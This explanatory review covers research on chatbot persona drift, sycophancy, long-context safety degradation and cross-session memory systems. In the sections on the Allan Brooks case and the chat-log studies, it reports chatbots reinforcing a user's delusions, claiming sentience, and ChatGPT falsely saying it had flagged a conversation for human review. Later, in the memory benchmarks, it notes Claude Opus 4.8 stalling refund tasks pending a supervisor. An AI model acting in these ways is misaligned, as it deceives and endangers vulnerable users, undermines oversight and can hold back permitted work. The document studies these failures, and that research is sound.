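Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona, but it would be fairer to say that the tether is loose on some subjects. Their conclusion fits the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, where models drifted without anyone trying to trick them. It fits the coding and writing conversations less well, and the insider-trading broker's return to the assistant persona suggests that the trained character also pulls models back.

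The study also doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible. It compared pretrained and finished models to find where the axis came from, but it didn't compare their drift or test versions from before and after preference training. The three models it tested are open, are not among the strongest, and did not reason at length before answering. Some movement along the axis may be desirable, since a good reply to a grieving user should sound less like a consultant's report. The problem in the case studies was that the replies also encouraged delusion and isolation.

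### Do instructions fade with length?

Earlier work on drift concerned characters that a developer assigns in the system prompt. According to Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues had Llama 2 70B talk to itself in 2024 and found significant drift within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues suggested attention decay as the explanation, meaning that the model gives less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows.

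If the system prompt has 200 tokens, each message has 300, and the model spreads its attention evenly, the system prompt gets 40% of that attention when the first message arrives and 4% after eight rounds. Real attention is selective, so the decline may be less steep. Llama 2 is also an old model, so the result is more useful as history than as an estimate for current assistants.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a test that holds length constant. They collected 57 long sessions with coding assistants, and the longest in their main analysis had 1,242 user turns. At several points they copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler of equal length. A judging model rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched a typical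 assistant's manner.

After filler, one model said it had no preferences, but after the real session it chose Python. Of 23 models tested on the main session, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after it than after filler. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about zero for Claude Opus 4.1. Length can't explain the difference, because the filler was just as long. Shuffled sessions and sessions about unrelated work caused similar shifts, so the cause seems to be real working text in general rather than the history of one task.

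Across the 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly afterwards. Most measurements used a fixed amount of recent text, which would tend to keep the gap constant, but runs with the full history showed the same pattern. Compaction made almost no difference, with an average change of −0.03 points over 169 compactions.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the full set of sessions, the main judge's scores showed an average gap of only 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, and other judges' scores differed on whether there was any decline. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6 had almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. A preference for Python is harmless. The practical drawbacks were longer answers and, in some older Claude models, more failures to follow a request for a single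 command with no introduction.

A reminder of about 78 tokens brought most models back to their usual manner. This is weaker evidence that reminders work than it seems, because the reminder included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which almost determines the answer to a question about its favourite language. On other formatting tasks, a reminder that didn't mention the persona worked just as well.

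### What happens when models talk to each other?

A model's own replies may also influence what it writes next. Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with another model. Debates between copies began similarly but diverged, with each model tending toward its own typical style. They call these end points attractor states, meaning patterns that a conversation settles into regardless of topic.

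The same tendency appeared when both participants had neutral roles and when the researchers repeated selected debates. When two different models debated, Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners toward its own habits, such as commenting on the debate itself, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

One of the paper's measures is less informative than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies, and treats any result above 1 as evidence of separate regions. The formula is equivalent to

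1 + (W_B + D²) / W_A

where W_A and W_B are the two models' spreads and D is the distance between their centres. It can never fall below 1, and two models with identical replies would score 2. Gemini Flash's 4.08 probably reflects a distinct style, but Nemotron's 1.50 is compatible with a great deal of overlap. The diverging paths and the repeat runs are better evidence.

A more extreme case is the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic described in 2025. Over 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with few words. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's last message. If every message strengthened a tendency by 10%, the tendency would be almost seven times as strong after 20 messages. Researchers still don't understand the phenomenon well. It shows that a conversation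 can drift far off course without a human pushing it, although each copy also influences the other.

### Does knowing the user make a model more agreeable?

Preference data can teach a model to agree with users, and text about a particular user can make it agree more. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 38 students at US colleges to use a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. They sent an average of 90 queries, and their conversations averaged about 34,000 tokens.

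The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. In each case, the forum's readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o marked the replies and agreed with the majority of three human markers 81.5% of the time.

Each model answered without context, after unrelated synthetic chats, after a participant's real chats, and with a short profile a model had extracted from those chats. The table gives the rate of sycophantic replies without context, followed by the estimated change in percentage points.

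| Model | No context | Unrelated chats | Participant's chats | Participant's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | no increase reported | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no increase reported | no significant change | no significant change |

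In the first three models, a profile had a much larger effect than the far longer conversation it came from, so length can't explain the difference. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the user's details. A profile without the instruction would have been a useful comparison.

The unrelated chats contained nothing about the participant, so their effect comes from extra text or from having an earlier conversation of any kind. They raised GPT 4.1 Mini's sycophancy about as much as the participant's own chats did. Llama 4 Scout's results are less reliable because the researchers excluded 55% of the synthetic contexts and 38% of the real ones after the model produced nonsense. The GPT 5.1 results show that an increase isn't inevitable.

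A model can also present issues from the user's point of view without openly agreeing. Participants rated, on a four-point scale, how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Adding participants' chats to the context had no significant effect overall. But when a model could infer a participant's politics very accurately, its explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher than when it could infer nothing. The subject of the earlier conversation therefore matters, since 90 questions about statistics homework may reveal little about a person's politics.

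Further training can reduce the influence of stored information about a user. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) measured how facts about a user change the reasoning a model writes out when it gives open-ended advice. Cues about the user's persona had medium to large effects. DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, both reduced the shift but didn't eliminate it, and some models became less capable or less helpful. The experiments covered only single replies from small and medium-sized open models, but they are evidence that preference training can correct part of this problem when the data targets it.

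### Harmless padding and refusals

None of those studies shows how length affects refusals. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding harmless text to requests for both harmful and benign tasks that require software tools. The padding ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and consisted of random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles or descriptions of other tasks. The request itself stayed the same, and nobody argued with the model.

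With random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens according to the paper's abstract, but to half the original rate, or about 40%, according to its results section. GPT-5 kept a high refusal rate throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at moderate context lengths, then more often near its context limit.

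Long padding also made some models worse at the tasks, so a lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so it could hardly have completed harmful ones. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so its extra refusals may come from confusion rather than greater caution, as Hadeliya and colleagues suggest.

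In the two models tested, performance also fell more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after, which left the instructions far back in the context. The random text is unlike any real conversation, and developers have since replaced these models, but the study isolates the effect of length well. It doesn't support the idea that length alone weakens refusals. A separate problem is that models that refuse a direct request sometimes give in to users who deliberately steer a long conversation toward harm.

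### The Allan Brooks transcripts

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history, came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. He repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real, and the chatbot reassured him more than fifty times, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues.

Steven Adler, who had previously led safety projects at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). The transcripts contain over a million words, too many to fit in even a million-token context window. For nearly a month, ChatGPT supported beliefs that the world's fate was in Brooks's hands, that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet's security, and that signals from his future self proved he couldn't die. It urged him to report the weaknesses to the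 US National Security Agency.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. The chatbot replied that it had flagged the exchange for human review as a serious incident, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that it had no ability to do this. Brooks then wrote to the company's support staff, whose first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered.

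When a chatbot is sycophantic, a user who keeps asking the same question can mistake its repeated agreement for evidence. Suppose a user gives a discovery a 10% chance of being real and believes that the chatbot is twice as likely to confirm a real discovery as a false one. Each confirmation doubles the odds, so five of them raise the user's estimate to 78%. If the chatbot would have said yes either way, the five answers gave no information about whether the discovery is real. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) formally models how sycophancy can produce such a spiral even in a perfectly rational user. Dohnány and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the user's beliefs shape the chatbot's replies and the replies strengthen those beliefs.

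The Brooks case doesn't show how much each possible cause contributed to ChatGPT's agreement. The subject invited grand claims, Brooks kept asking for confirmation, and each yes became part of the text ChatGPT used to write its next answer. Nobody has rerun the conversation with a more sceptical first reply, or put Brooks's later questions to the model in a new session. Comparing those answers with the originals would show how much of the agreement came from the accumulated conversation.

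A similar pattern appears in a larger collection of logs. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels had fair to good agreement with human labels. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

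Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. This could be because models drift as conversations lengthen, or because such messages keep people talking. Moore and colleagues found that conversations tended to continue for substantially longer after expressions of romance or friendship, which fits the second explanation. The sample contained only people who had come to harm, so it doesn't show how often long conversations end this way.

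### What have developers changed?

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a model that provides a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, after many messages, offers an answer that violates its safeguards.

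This is important evidence because OpenAI can see how its models behave in actual use. But it published no failure rates at different lengths and didn't separate the effect of length from that of the user's distress or persistence. The degradation happens within a conversation. The weights stay the same, so a new session would start with the safety training intact.

By October 2025, OpenAI had added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, retrained its default model with help from mental health clinicians, and begun sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the latest models remained over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. Clinicians judging such replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so the exact figure depends on whose standard the test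 used.

The next major update addressed danger that becomes clear only gradually, such as an ordinary-looking request that follows earlier signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training on such cases, along with short safety notes that can carry over to other conversations for a limited time. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

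These gains suggest that the earlier training didn't cover long conversations, and that better training can help. They don't show how much preference training contributed, because OpenAI changed several things and tested them internally. Adler has also warned, according to a Santa Clara University article on chatbot psychosis, that companies tend to publish findings that reflect well on them.

Anthropic's results for July's Opus 5 show that a model's performance on single messages and in conversations can still differ widely. The table gives the percentage of acceptable responses in tests about suicide and self-harm. In the conversation tests, another model plays the user.

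| Model | Single message, no system prompt | Conversation, no system prompt | Conversation, with claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 61 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3 | 58 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3 | 69 | 90 |

The tests differ in more than length. A conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout, and the simulated user has a persona, goals and tactics. Stricter scoring explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. If each reply were acceptable 99.3% of the time and failures were independent, it would take about 50 replies for the pass rate to fall to 69%. Harder situations and pressure from the simulated user probably account for much of the rest.

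The system prompt on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, improved all three models' results without any change to their weights. Anthropic had added instructions to keep replies concise, avoid naming methods of self-harm and leave diagnosis to professionals. Part of Opus 5's gain may come from reasoning before it answers, which is always on in claude.ai but was off in some of the other runs. The conversation scores have margins of error of 6 to 14 points, so small differences between models mean little.

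Progress has been uneven since then. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on its multi-turn safety tests. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5 had handled only 54% of the suicide and self-harm conversations appropriately.

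## What lets an assistant remember between sessions, and how well does it work?

An assistant can remember a user between sessions only if software outside the model saves information from one session and puts it into the context window of a later one. ChatGPT and Claude both have such software. In tests, memory systems often recall a single fact that never changed, but they lose details and keep outdated facts. Even when the right fact is in the context window, the model sometimes fails to use it.

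### Why a tuned model forgets

Preference training finishes before the user's first message, and it pools the choices of many people. Suppose 98 of every 100 raters prefer a satay recipe to a plain noodle recipe, and the other two, who are allergic to peanuts, prefer the plain one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model fits these choices best when it scores satay 3.9 points higher, which is ln(0.98 / 0.02). The two allergic raters only make the gap smaller. A model trained on this score will favour satay for everyone whose prompt doesn't mention an allergy.

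A model's weights don't change while it is in use. During a conversation, the model keeps a "key–value cache" of intermediate results for the tokens it has already read, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Recall to Forgetting* that the system discards this cache when the interaction ends.

Training can still teach a model how to treat a note about a user. If some training prompts include the line "The user is allergic to peanuts" and the preferred replies avoid peanuts, the model can learn to respect whatever allergy a later note mentions. Some evidence suggests that tuned models make better use of notes. Terranova, Ross and Birch (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering*, ranked six ways of giving small models access to past conversations. One of them combined passages retrieved from the conversation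 with examples of earlier answers and the model's written reflections on its mistakes. Adding these examples to retrieval worsened its average rank from 2.2 to 3.5 with the pretrained version of Llama 3.2 3B, but improved it from 4.5, the worst of the six, to 1.8 with the tuned version. The tuned version had gone through more than one kind of post-training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of preference-based fine-tuning.

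### Four ways to bring a fact back

Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy in March, in a conversation about noodles. In June, while asking about travel insurance, the user says that hospital tests have shown the allergy is to cashews, not peanuts. In September, the user asks for a noodle recipe in a new session. A good memory system should lead the model to suggest one without cashews.

The simplest method is to replay every past conversation in the context window. This keeps both statements, in order, so the model can see which is newer. But a user who had one 24,000-token conversation a day would fill a million-token window in six weeks. If the application then dropped the oldest text first, the March conversation would be gone before May and the June correction before August. Even while all the text fits, the user or developer pays to process it for every request, and the model may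 overlook a remark about cashews in the middle.

An application can also use compaction and pass only a summary to the next session. The allergy is lost if the March summary becomes "User wanted quick noodle recipes", and distorted if it becomes "User doesn't like peanuts", which records a medical fact as a preference. Repeated summarising increases the risk. If each rewrite had a 95% chance of preserving the allergy, it would have a 36% chance of surviving 20 rewrites.

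Two results in *MINTEVAL* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrate these risks. MemAgent, a system that rewrites a single running memory as it reads a text, generally scored higher when it read larger chunks and so rewrote its memory fewer times. SimpleMem, which compresses text heavily, did fairly well on short, simple stories but much worse on Wikipedia edit histories, where it often lost track of which revision contained a fact. In the allergy example, the same problem could leave a summary with "allergic to peanuts" and "allergic to cashews" but no dates.

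Retrieval leaves the transcripts as they are and searches them. The software cuts them into passages and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the new request, then picks the passages with the highest similarity, usually

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

where q is the vector for the request and d the vector for a passage. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A request for noodles is close in meaning to the March conversation and far from one about travel insurance. If the software fetches the ten closest passages, it may find the peanuts and miss the cashews. Nothing has vanished from the store, but the model receives an outdated fact.

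The fourth method is to have a model write a profile or a set of short files, with entries such as "Allergy: peanuts". To keep the profile accurate, the model has to identify the remark in March as worth saving, and the message about insurance in June as a change to an existing entry. Many systems are bad at the second step. Lee and colleagues studied two that can add, edit or delete entries, and found that additions made up 77% of their operations on average, even though the texts consisted largely of revisions. Listing both allergies would keep this user safe but rule out peanuts unnecessarily, while listing only the old one could lead the assistant to suggest a cashew stir-fry.

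Overwriting also has a drawback, because an assistant can't tell what the user said in March from a profile that contains only "Allergy: cashews". The systems that Lee and colleagues tested averaged 47.5% accuracy on questions about the latest value of a fact and 21.0% on questions about an earlier value.

### What ChatGPT and Claude remember

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes the model wrote during conversations, mostly after a strong cue such as "remember this". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026), these notes tended to become outdated. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through many past chats and assembles what seems useful. A stronger version became the basis of ChatGPT's memory in June 2026. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with categories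 such as work, hobbies and travel, rather than a list of separate facts.

The new system is meant to revise entries as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The same process could pick up the remark about cashews without the user asking. But the profile condenses many chats, so it may leave the remark out. Users can read and correct a memory summary, but OpenAI warns that it may omit details that the system still uses. If the peanut allergy is missing from the summary, the system may therefore still use it.

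OpenAI has advised users to rely on saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always remember, because the model doesn't retain every detail of past chats. This is sensible advice for facts such as an allergy. Users of the new system can switch back to the older list of saved memories where that option is available.

According to OpenAI figures reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, its accuracy on questions affected by the passage of time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, and its adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. The preference test is the closest to the allergy case, since OpenAI's examples of preferences include being vegetarian, and ChatGPT still failed it almost three times in ten. OpenAI designed these tests itself, so they are a better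 guide to ChatGPT's progress than to how it compares with other assistants.

Claude saves notes on individual topics as the user chats, and each new session can draw on them, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users on paid plans can also ask it to search their past chats, which it does by retrieval. Each project, a separate workspace for related chats, has its own memory, so an allergy mentioned in a meal-planning project would not carry over to an ordinary chat.

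With its default settings, Claude would not save the allergy, because Anthropic excludes health and other sensitive subjects unless the user opts in. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude will remember for recipes once the user has opted in. The setting is not retroactive, so if the user turned it on in April, Claude would still have no note of an allergy mentioned in March, although a search of past chats might find it. This failure to store a fact comes from a privacy rule, so improving the model would not change it.

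In Claude, as in ChatGPT, a memory can outlast the conversation it came from. The table draws on the help pages of both companies.

| Action | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the chat | A separate saved memory can remain | Topics saved from the chat remain |
| Delete the memory | The chat remains in the history | The chat remains, and a search can find it |
| Turn memory off | Past chats remain, and ChatGPT may draw on them again if the user turns memory back on | "Pause" keeps the topics but stops using them; "reset" deletes them permanently |
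| Start a private chat | Creates no memories, but can use existing ones if the user allows it | Creates no memories, and later searches don't include it |

ChatGPT has a "Don't mention this again" option, which makes the model less likely to bring a subject up but does not delete the source. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Anthropic's older memory system, which summarised a user's chats every 24 hours, removed deleted conversations from the summary. In the new system, users who delete a conversation have to delete the related topics themselves.

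### What the standard tests measure

LoCoMo, from 2024, is a set of ten synthetic conversations between two people, each spread over up to 35 sessions. Some of its 1,986 questions are about single facts, facts from several places, or dates, and some also need general knowledge. Others have no answer in the conversation, and the correct response is to say so. In the runs by Terranova and colleagues, a whole conversation took about 23,000 tokens, a small fraction of a current context window.

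LongMemEval has 500 questions about chat histories of around 115,000 tokens and covers five abilities. For the user with the allergy, they would correspond to questions like these:

- Extracting information: what did I say I was allergic to in March?
- Reasoning over several sessions: how many of the dishes you have suggested contain cashews?
- Reasoning about time: how long after I first mentioned an allergy did I get the test results?
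- Updating knowledge: what am I allergic to now?
- Abstaining: what is my sister allergic to, if I have never mentioned it?

BEAM, from 2025, extends this kind of test to histories of up to ten million tokens. That is ten times the context window of Anthropic's latest models, so an application could not give them a history of that length all at once.

A good score on these tests is weaker evidence of a good memory than it seems. Uddin and colleagues found that 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's need evidence from at most two sessions. Mishra and Mishra (2026) object in *When Does Memory Help?* that all three tests check whether a model can answer questions about a conversation, not whether it acts on what it remembers. For example, QwenLong-L1.5's gain on LongMemEval doesn't show that, when asked for a recipe, the model would use a fact from an old chat without being reminded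 of it.

Terranova and colleagues compared methods on LoCoMo using GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model. For answerable questions, the scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words scores lower.

| Question type | Full history | Retrieval | Retrieval with reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 31.8 | 30.0 | 32.2 |
| Several facts | 19.9 | 31.8 | 40.7 |
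| Dates and times | 12.2 | 11.6 | 12.2 |
| General knowledge | 55.9 | 49.4 | 51.9 |
| No answer available | 52.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |
| Tokens per question | 23,132 | 649 | 969 |

Retrieval did better on questions that needed several facts and on questions without an answer, and it used 97% fewer tokens. The reflections helped the model combine facts, but Terranova and colleagues wrote them using the correct answers for one of the ten conversations, an advantage the other methods lacked.

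A high score on the unanswerable questions can also make a weak system look careful. Qwen2.5 7B with retrieval and reflections scored 95.6 on them but only 6.5 on questions that combine several facts. A system that always replied "no information available" would score 100 on the unanswerable questions and 0 on the multi-fact ones, and it would give the same reply when asked about an allergy the user had already mentioned.

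### When facts stop being true

Uddin and colleagues built Memora, a benchmark centered on facts that change. It simulates ten users over a week, a month or a quarter, and the quarterly histories average 1,991 sessions. Answering a question about these quarterly histories takes evidence from 28 sessions on average, and the relevant facts have changed or been withdrawn about 15 times. The tasks are remembering (such as reproducing a to-do list), reasoning (such as working out what is left of a budget) and recommending (such as suggesting a film after the user's taste has changed).

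Each question comes with a list of facts that the reply should reflect and a list of outdated facts that it should not. The score is

FAMA = max(0, P − λ · (1 − A)), where λ = N_out / (N_in + N_out)

P is the share of current facts that the reply uses correctly, and A is the share of outdated facts that it avoids. N_in and N_out are the lengths of the two lists. Suppose a September meal plan should reflect three facts (the user is vegetarian, likes noodles and can't eat cashews) and should no longer treat peanuts as dangerous, so λ is 0.25. A plan that respects all three facts but still excludes peanuts scores 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. The penalty is mild when only one of several facts has changed, even if that fact is the important one.

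The researchers gave four language models as much of the history as would fit and compared them with six memory systems that all used GPT-4o mini to write the answers. The table shows selected results, scored out of 100.

| System | Remembering: week | Quarter | Recommending: week | Quarter | Reasoning: week | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 25.3 | 23.4 | 54.8 | 53.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
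| Gemini 3 Pro, with reasoning | 21.0 | 18.1 | 43.4 | 50.8 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| A-Mem | 71.8 | 40.8 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| LangMem | 71.2 | 39.1 | 48.9 | 33.9 | 30.0 | 11.0 |
| MemoBase | 43.6 | 15.2 | 68.9 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 1.0 |

A-Mem and LangMem, with a much weaker model, scored far higher than GPT-5.2 at remembering. GPT-5.2 beat all six memory systems at recommending over a quarter, perhaps because a plausible suggestion can earn credit without exact recall. Uddin and colleagues describe the benefit of memory systems as marginal, which is fair for that kind of recommending but too harsh for remembering. None of the systems could reason reliably over a long history.

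Outdated facts became a bigger problem for the memory systems as their stores grew. The average penalty for using such facts, summed across the three tasks (maximum 300 points), rose from 18 points after a week to 30 after a quarter. The language models' penalties fell over the same period, but only because much of the older history no longer fit in their context windows.

The researchers also examined 25 errors on each of the three tasks, all made by the best memory system for that task. On the recommending task, 16 errors came from an old preference that the system had not dropped. For example, it suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. On the remembering task, 18 errors came from retrieving only some of the necessary facts, as did all 25 on the reasoning task.

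### Acting on the latest value

A model that can state the latest fact may still act on an old one. Mishra and Mishra tested this with agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. For example, a customer might agree to a $40 refund in one session and then to $25 instead in a later one. In a third session, the customer asks for the agreed refund without naming the amount, and a program checks how much the agent paid.

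The agents could get the amount only from memory, and without memory they completed almost none of these tasks. The table shows the percentage they completed with each kind of memory when the fact had changed, averaged over the three areas. GPT-4.1 mini maintained the memory in every case, so the columns differ only in the agent.

| Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
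| Full replay | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Summary, rewritten after each session | 100 | 97 | 93 |
| Store of facts, overwritten when they change | 90 | 97 | 91 |
| Retrieval of past passages | 72 | 58 | 48 |

Retrieval did worst because it returned old and new values together without indicating which was current. Its results also varied widely across task types and repeated runs. With retrieval, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 95% of the IT tasks but only 30% of the personal-assistant tasks. GPT-4.1 mini's success rate on the customer-support tasks was 45%, 90% and 75% in three runs, so a single run could have been misleading.

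Summaries did well on histories of only four to six sessions with a few key facts, so the result may not contradict the warning about compaction. Rewriting a short summary naturally replaces the old $40 with the new $25. An earlier version of the summary method, which cut off text beyond a certain length, completed at most 15% of the tasks in any area, so how a developer builds a memory system can matter as much as its type.

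In a first round with GPT-4.1 mini, the model completed 75% to 100% of the tasks with changed facts, depending on the area, when it used only the store of facts. Adding retrieval lowered this to 50% to 80%, because the retrieved passages brought back values that the store had overwritten. ChatGPT and Claude also draw on both written memories and past chats, so they may have the same problem, although Mishra and Mishra tested neither product.

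In the same round, retrieval returned the latest value in 55 cases, and the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. The true count may be somewhat higher than 30, because a human check found that the software sometimes missed values the agent had used in a different format. Still, many of these failures happened after retrieval had succeeded.

Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the updated refund tasks, even with the full history. In the transcripts, it quoted the remembered amounts, noted that their only support was earlier messages repeating the customer's own claims, and requested a supervisor's approval. A shop may want this, so a failure to act isn't always a mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all of the same tasks with full replay, summaries or a store of facts, and 75% with retrieval.

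### When does the full history win?

Full replay handled changed facts best in Mishra and Mishra's test, but it had other weaknesses. With GPT-4.1 mini, it completed only 60% of the customer-support tasks that required several facts, although every fact was in the window. It also cost more. To compare costs, the researchers calculated

extra success per dollar = (success with memory − success without) / (cost with memory − cost without)

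In each area, the most cost-effective method achieved 2.7 to 3.9 times as much extra success per dollar as full replay. On the easiest customer-support tasks, a session cost $0.00046 without memory, $0.00066 with a store of facts and $0.00126 with full replay. These costs are small because the histories were short. A real user's history might be hundreds of times longer, and the cost of replay grows with it.

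On LoCoMo, the tuned Llama 3.2 3B did better with the full conversation than with plain retrieval on all five types of question, while Qwen2.5 7B did better with retrieval on all five. Hand-picked passages also worked better than the full chat history in Hong and colleagues' tests.

*MINTEVAL* tests memory systems with 15,600 questions about simple stories, long dialogues, Wikipedia revisions and changes to software. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writing the answers, the best memory system, MemAgent, averaged 33.4%, compared with 29.5% for plain retrieval and 21.0% for the full history. However, the researchers limited Qwen's input to 65,000 tokens, while the dialogues averaged 274,000, so the model often didn't receive the full history. When Lee and colleagues switched to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a limit of a million tokens, the full-history result improved by 55.7%. If that is a relative gain,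 the new score is about 33%, level with MemAgent's.

Taken together, these studies favour replaying the full history when it fits easily in the context window and the answer depends on the order of events. Memory systems work better when the history is too long or too expensive to replay, or when a few passages contain everything needed to answer.

### Where the fact goes missing

If the assistant suggests cashews in September, the system may have failed in any of four ways. It may never have stored the June remark, or it may have stored it without removing the old entry. It may also have stored the remark correctly but failed to retrieve it, or retrieved it and suggested cashews anyway. These failures lead to the same wrong answer but need different remedies.

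*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) scored these steps separately for 20 models. The benchmark, published in October, has 61,210 questions about 3,065 simulated histories of about 17 sessions each. "Stored" in the table is the share of reference entries that the model extracted from the conversations. "Updated" is an F1 score for adding and deleting the right entries when something changed. For each question, "Found" is the share of the needed entries that the model ranked highest. The last two columns show the percentage of correct answers when the researchers supplied the right entries and when the model relied on the memory it had built.

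| Model | Stored | Updated | Found | Answers from supplied entries | Answers from own memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 18.6 | 31.7 | 62.1 | 95.0 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.4 | 25.5 | 56.1 | 96.3 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.3 | 28.0 | 58.9 | 85.2 | 42.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.2 | 13.7 | 43.9 | 90.9 | 47.4 |

The low storage scores are less serious than they look. Kimi K3 answered three quarters of the questions from its own memory after storing less than a fifth of the reference entries, which means many of those entries can't have been essential. About 8% of its correct answers had no support in the entries it retrieved. Deletion is a more serious weakness. On average, 78% of the four proprietary models' deletions were wrong, as were 84% of the open models'. A wrong deletion could erase the record of a current allergy for every later session.

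The final score also depends on how often a model declines to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro stored more of the reference entries than any other model, but it declined to answer 42% of the questions, all of which had answers. Tao and colleagues therefore advise reading the final score alongside the refusal rate and the share of answers that the retrieved entries support.

All four models in the table used the right entries well when given only those entries. The task is harder when old and new versions appear together. On *MINTEVAL*'s Wikipedia questions, the evidence was missing from the retrieved text or the memory in 42% of cases. The model answered only a little over half of the remaining 58% correctly.

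### What further preference training could affect

Preference training can most plausibly improve the step of using a note, because the note is already in the context window and a rater can see at once whether a reply, such as a recipe, respects it. Training pairs could include an old and a new entry, with the preferred reply following the new one. They would also need cases where the model should disregard the profile, since profiles can make models more sycophantic. Opus 4.8's behaviour shows that more use of memory isn't always better. Mishra and Mishra suspect that safety training made Opus 4.8 wary of acting on remembered claims.

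Updating is also a reasonable target for preference training when the assistant itself edits the profile. A rater who sees the entry "Allergy: peanuts", the June message and two proposed edits can easily choose the better one. Storing is harder to judge this way because a rater in March can't know which details will matter in September. An allergy is an obvious thing to save, but the name of a camera lens may not be. Preference training also can't override a product rule against saving health information.

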